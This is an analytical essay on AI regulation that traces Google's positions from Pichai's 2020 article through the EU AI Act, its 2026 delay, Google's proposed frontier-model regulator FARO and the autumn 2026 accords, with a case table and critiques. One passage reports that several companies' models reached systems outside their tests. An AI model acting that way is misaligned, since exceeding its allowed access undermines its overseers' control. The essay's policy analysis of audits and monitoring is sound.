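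Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its use appears on a list that includes scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who can get a loan and identifying people remotely by their biometric data. The lawmakers kept the White Paper's exceptions for hiring and biometric identification but replaced its two-part test with a list of uses.

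Google got part of what it wanted on assessment. Under Article 43 of the Act, the maker of a CV-screening tool carries out its own conformity assessment, without an outside body. But it must assess the tool against binding requirements, whereas Google had asked for guidance.

The Act also imposes transparency duties, which require, for example, that chatbot users know they are dealing with AI and that providers mark AI-generated content. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks and include the models behind chatbots.

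As of December 2026, the main high-risk duties do not yet apply. The EU had planned to start them in August 2026 for the listed uses, but Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, the systems affected include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. The duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028.

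The EU's stated reasons were that companies needed technical standards to show them how to comply, and that member states were late in setting up the bodies to supervise them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026.

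The Omnibus also moved the Act some way towards the sectoral approach that Google preferred. Where existing product law gives equivalent protection, the Commission may now limit the matching duties in the Act. The European Union narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so AI that only adds convenience or improves a product's performance does not count. Machinery moved to a "sectoral approach" to avoid overlapping rules, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the Omnibus's effects on other laws.

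In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had mainly gained time. That is fair for a company selling hiring software, which gets 16 more months before much the same duties begin, but less fair for a machinery maker. The EU also added the new ban and, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) noted, gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, so it did not loosen everything.

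### Five systems under four texts

The differences are easier to see in particular cases. "No answer" means that the text gives no rule for the case.

| System | Pichai's article | White Paper | Summary of Google's response | AI Act in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI heart monitor | Start from existing medical-device rules | High-risk; assessment within existing product checks | Existing medical review expands to cover AI | High-risk if device law requires an outside check; duties from August 2028 |
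| Hospital appointment system | No answer | Normally not high-risk | No answer; asks for a more nuanced definition | Normally not high-risk |
| CV-screening tool | No answer | Always high-risk | Self-assessment, unless an existing review covers it | High-risk; duties from December 2027 |
| Live face recognition in a street | No answer; warns of "nefarious uses" | Always high-risk; debate on whether to allow it | No answer; Google's own principles exclude mass surveillance | Banned for police, with narrow exceptions; otherwise high-risk, with duties from December 2027 |
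| General-purpose chatbot | No answer | Depends on sector and use | No answer | Duties on the model since August 2025; users must know it is AI since August 2026 |

Pichai gives an answer in his article only for the heart monitor, the case where Google and the EU disagreed least. Postponing the EU's rules also matters least in that case, because medical-device law applies in the meantime. Job applicants have no equivalent check until December 2027, only the general laws on discrimination and data protection.

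Existing law does more to protect passers-by from facial recognition. The EU's ban on police use of the technology does not cover shops or stadiums, but the GDPR's limits on biometric data do, so Pichai's reliance on the GDPR is fairly well justified here.

### Why general-purpose models need different rules

Rules organised by sector and use work best when a system has a definite purpose. The maker of a CV-screening tool decides what it is for, so a regulator can ask whom it might harm. A general-purpose model can write a birthday poem for one customer and rank job applicants for another, and its maker may not know about either. A regulator who judges the model by its use must either wait until someone does something risky with it or treat it as high-risk for everything, including harmless tasks.

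Google concluded that suppliers of AI components should have few duties. In its *Recommendations*, it compared a supplier to a brickmaker, who cannot predict every building made from the bricks. Google wanted the organisation that deploys a system to assess the risks and make any required disclosures, since only that organisation knows how it will use the system.

The comparison works for harms that depend on how a model is used, but it is much weaker when the model itself is faulty. If a model has learned to mark down women's CVs, every hiring tool built on it may do the same, and the employers who buy those tools can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. Google observed in the same paper that companies building on open-source models often have no reliable way to find out where the training data came from. Some dangers also aren't specific to one sector, such as a model's ability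 to help users write malicious software.

The European Commission's White Paper had suggested giving each duty to whoever was best placed to deal with the risk, which would have left some duties with developers. But the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states' governments added one during the negotiations. It would be harsh to criticise Pichai for overlooking a problem in January 2020 that the Commission's own bill did not address more than a year later.

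According to European Parliament Research, the Act regulates these models by their capabilities rather than by sector. Providers must document their models, and providers of the most capable models must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold regulators can apply without knowing how people will use the model.

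These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them during the first year. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules on particular uses also apply. A company that builds a CV-screening tool on a general-purpose model will take on the high-risk duties itself in December 2027, and the model's provider must give it the technical information needed to meet them.

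## Did Google's later positions match the article?

Google's later policy papers mostly match the article. From 2021 to 2026 the company kept saying that AI needed regulation, that this regulation should rely mainly on existing law, and that regulators should consider benefits as well as harms. But in 2025 it dropped the pledge on surveillance that Pichai had cited as a sign of good faith, and in June 2026 it proposed a new organisation to oversee the most advanced models, an idea that was not in the article.

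### Whether AI needs a law

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Pichai published a second article in the Financial Times, *Building AI responsibly is the only race that really matters*. He still thought AI was too important not to regulate, and he added that it was too important not to regulate well. Google has used the line ever since. The word "well" lets Google support regulation in general while opposing any particular bill as badly made. Some bills are badly made, but this flexibility makes Google's general support for regulation hard to test.

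Google opposed California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and hire independent auditors every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. Less than two years after the veto, Google proposed published safety plans, annual audits and the same threshold of 10^26 calculations, but with an industry-funded body in charge instead of a state prosecutor. Google may have changed its mind as models became more capable, or it may have objected mainly to who would enforce the bill.

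The article had put companies' own principles ahead of government regulation. Google changed its principles on 4 February 2025, removing the whole list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and any surveillance that broke international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. They also pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together on AI that supports national security.

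These reasons explain the change on weapons better than the change on surveillance. A ban on weapons work is awkward for a company that wants to help democracies defend themselves, but it is harder to see why such a company would need the freedom to build surveillance tools that break international norms. Google did not announce that it would build such tools. In its new principles it still promises oversight in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but this is a general standard that Google interprets itself, and it replaced a specific refusal.

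The change supports the article's case for law and weakens its case for trusting companies. Pichai wrote that companies could not leave the use of AI to market forces, but five years later Google cited competition as a reason to drop its limits. Google withdrew its surveillance pledge in a blog post, which it could not have done if the pledge had been law.

### Existing rules or new ones

Billy Perrigo reported in Time in June 2023 that Google and Microsoft had lobbied EU officials to put the AI Act's strictest requirements on companies that apply a general-purpose model to a high-risk use, rather than on those that build it. This was the brickmaker argument from Google's *Recommendations*, and the EU accepted only part of it.

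Google made a similar case in Washington. In its 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Google asked for a "risk-based approach to AI applications based on existing regulations", which closely matches the 2020 article. It also wanted the federal government to pre-empt "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI, so pre-emption alone would have removed the state rules without replacing them.

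Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published in June 2026, proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). Companies would pay for it and a federal agency would supervise it. The agency could be the Commerce Department, the Treasury or the Department of Energy. Google also softened its tone on the states, noting that it had supported state laws on frontier safety, though it thought the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security. It did not specify whether state laws would remain in force.

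A company would deal with FARO roughly as follows:

1. It becomes a member once it has developed a frontier model. At first that would mean a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.
2. It publishes a safety framework and keeps to it. The framework sets out levels of risk and the safeguards for each, protects unreleased models from theft, and says what the company will do in an emergency.
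3. Each year an independent auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. The auditor works from a standard set of documents, and the company can respond to the findings and plan corrections before the report becomes final. The report then goes to FARO in confidence.
4. Before releasing a materially new model, the company attests to FARO that it followed the framework and tested the model properly. If the model advances the state of the art in a sensitive area of national security, the government gets early access to it.
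5. Later, once FARO has adopted technical standards, auditors could test the models themselves against them.

The "procedural" audits in step 3 check only whether a company followed its own framework. Suppose the framework says that the company will test whether each model can help make biological weapons, and add safeguards if the model scores above 80. A procedural auditor can check whether the company ran the test and added safeguards when required, but does not assess whether the test was good or whether 80 was too high. Judging that would require the "substantive" audits of step 5, for which Google gave no date.

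Google wanted to promptly replace the training threshold with a test of what a model can do. FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would assess whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This makes sense, because a model's size doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. It is also the biggest change since 2020. Pichai divided AI by industry then, but no industry regulator is responsible for a model that can help someone make a pathogen.

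How much power FARO would have is less clear. Google wrote that the bodies it used as models, such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), "write and enforce binding rules on their members". FINRA, which brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees, can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. But Google also listed the American Medical Association, which cannot stop anyone from practising medicine, since state boards issue the licences. The paper named no penalties and did not say that FARO could block a release. Kent Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, called the audits "voluntary" when he announced the paper in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. Under the paper's plan, laboratories "could" hire auditors for now and "could be required" to undergo substantive audits later, so the scheme might not bind any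 of them in its first years.

Hassabis proposed something stronger: a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if needed, as Constantin (2026) reported in July in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*.

Google wanted existing law, amended in places, to cover all AI less advanced than frontier models. It argued that using AI to do something illegal is already illegal, that a separate regime would duplicate or contradict existing laws, and that chatbots raise consumer protection questions that have little to do with national security. It said regulators should look at "outputs, not inputs", meaning the harm a system causes rather than how developers built it.

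Google asked for several new duties under federal law that are far more definite than anything Pichai proposed in 2020. Chatbots would have to remind children regularly that they are not talking to a person, avoid encouraging emotional dependence, and interrupt a conversation about suicide to offer crisis services. The law would ban game-like rewards that keep children using chatbots. Generative AI services would have to put machine-readable watermarks in what they produce, which responds to Pichai's concern about deepfakes. The watermarks Google suggested include its own, SynthID. On hiring, Google supported "meaningful human oversight in critical employment decisions" but proposed no check before an employer starts using a tool. It did not discuss facial recognition.

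### Proportionality

Pichai ended the 2020 article by writing that the biggest risk "may be" a failure to use AI to improve lives. In 2026 Google dropped the "may", writing that "the greatest risk of all would be missing out on AI's life-changing benefits". This stronger claim is odd in a paper that proposes a regulator because some models might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The benefits could still be larger than the dangers, but Google did not estimate either. The two risks also differ in kind, because nobody can undo an engineered pandemic, whereas a country can still adopt a medical AI system two years late.

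Otherwise FARO fits Pichai's idea of proportionate regulation fairly well. A few companies with the most dangerous products would have the heaviest duties, and a start-up selling a scheduling tool would have none of them. People can still dispute Google's view of which harms are serious enough to need a new institution.

In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, a 2026 critique for Tech Policy Press, Gregory Gondwe, who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, argued that Google had sorted harms into exceptional ones that deserve a regulator and familiar ones that existing law can handle. Most existing laws depend on identifying a specific act, a clearly injured person and a responsible institution, but many harms from AI don't take that form. When search engines and chatbots summarise a local newspaper's reporting, the paper may lose readers and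 advertising although nobody has copied an article. When managers use automated tools to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals, each decision may look minor, but together they shift power away from workers.

The newspaper is a good example because Google runs the search engine. Google's products summarise other people's reporting, so it has an interest in leaving the effects to existing copyright law and voluntary deals, as the paper recommended. Gondwe gave Google too little credit for the new duties it proposed on children's chatbots, but those duties would not help the newspaper or the job applicant. That doesn't mean either needs a body like FARO. A right to appeal automated decisions, which Gondwe also wanted lawmakers to examine, could go into employment law.

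Gondwe's other worry was regulatory capture. The companies FARO would supervise would also fund it, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board, and Google wanted the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". If speed counts as a national interest, a regulator who wants to delay a release can look unpatriotic. Gondwe did not reject the plan but asked for a board with a public-interest majority, funding required by law and administered independently, public summaries of the audits, and limits on officials moving between FARO and the companies.

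Walker defended the plan in July on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). He argued that new models arrive every few months while a law can stay fixed for years, and that a privately funded body could pay computer scientists market rates. He also said that FARO would add to testing by classified government agencies and the national laboratories, not replace it. The host, Kevin Frazier, asked whether big technology companies were building a "regulatory moat" to keep out competitors. Walker said these were the right questions and that FARO should learn from similar bodies about its board and incentives, but he did not say what it should learn.

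The argument about speed and salaries is a good reason to hire outside the civil service but a weak reason to give companies seats on the board, since a body can charge companies fees and consult their engineers without letting them vote. The barrier to new competitors is a smaller problem at first, because only companies that already build frontier models would join. It would matter more to a newcomer that reached the frontier later and found that its rivals had helped write the standards.

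Frazier also raised the opposite danger. The Securities and Exchange Commission has tightened its control over FINRA, and FARO might likewise become the slow government agency that Google wants to avoid. Walker replied that standards had to keep pace with the technology, which is the proposal's aim but does not protect FARO from that outcome. Gondwe's proposals conflict with Frazier's concern, since most measures that would make FARO more accountable would also make it slower.

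### International alignment

Pichai had not said whose core values countries should agree on, and Google has since mostly favored America's. In its Action Plan comments, five years after Pichai's Brussels speech on partnership, Google urged the administration to work with "aligned countries" on tests for frontier AI and to promote widely adopted technical standards, but also to combat "restrictive foreign AI barriers". Google's summary of those comments did not name the EU, although the EU by then had the best-known AI law outside the United States.

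Google still agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that helps companies show they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Walker announced the decision on 30 July 2025, but complained that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe. He objected to departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. Meta had refused to sign. Google's decision is decent evidence that it will work within binding foreign rules it dislikes, though the Act's duties would have applied to it either way.

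Google proposed that other governments sign reciprocity agreements with the United States, so that a model FARO had verified would automatically count as verified in their countries. Google wrote that FARO "could set the global benchmark" this way. Reciprocity would spare companies repeated tests and help countries that have few specialists. Gondwe objected that it could leave much of the world with standards that American companies had helped to write, and that a body concerned with weapons and hacking might give little weight to poor performance in local languages or weak protections for workers.

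When Frazier asked whether other countries would trust a system so rooted in the United States, Walker answered that FARO would draw on international standards bodies and that work with other countries could proceed in parallel. He also noted that most of the leading AI companies were American. That makes American oversight necessary, but it does not give a French or Kenyan regulator much reason to accept the results without checking them, especially while the audits are procedural and the reports confidential. The EU would give up more than most by accepting them, because its law already lets the Commission evaluate models itself.

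### What Google signed in autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump had ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies that train frontier models should have four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

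*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called the accord Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet" and said it made industry self-regulation official. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their tests. *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (IANS, 2026) reported that Trump considered the accord "morally binding" and said his administration was thinking about a committee of about ten people to monitor the industry. Pichai said that "the president has asked us as an industry to step up" and compared the new processes to large companies' financial controls.

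The comparison with financial controls is only partly right. Large companies have internal controls and outside auditors, but securities law also requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, and regulators can punish them for false ones. The accord provides for auditors but has no comparable law behind it. It is also weaker than Google's June proposal, since the outside auditor would report to the company's own board rather than to a government-supervised body. Trump argued that companies would prevent failures anyway because their reputations and businesses were at risk, which is close to the reliance on market forces that Pichai had rejected in 2020. Signing did not commit Pichai to that view, and publicly refusing the president would have been damaging. But the arrangement he signed gives government regulation almost no role for now.

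Within a week Manyika was again making the case for regulation. In October, Kanchwala reported in *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* on a Bloomberg interview in which Manyika presented oversight as a responsibility shared by industry, government and society. Manyika also said that "Capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities." Taken literally, this goes further than the 2020 article, because a company that believed this would sometimes have to stop developing a model until its safeguards caught up, though Kanchwala's account mentions no rule that would require it to.

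Google then stayed out of an international agreement on much the same subject. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, "building on existing frameworks" and supported by shared technical standards. It also states that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone, which echoes Pichai's article. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) lists Google, Meta, China and the United States among those that had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

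Google's missing signature on the Paris Call is only limited evidence of its position. The declaration set no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, criticised it as weak. Google may have objected to a particular clause, or may have preferred a process led by the United States, as its FARO paper suggests. Still, the declaration asked for the kind of alignment that Pichai had called "critical", and signing it would have required little of Google. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, six weeks after signing the White House accord.
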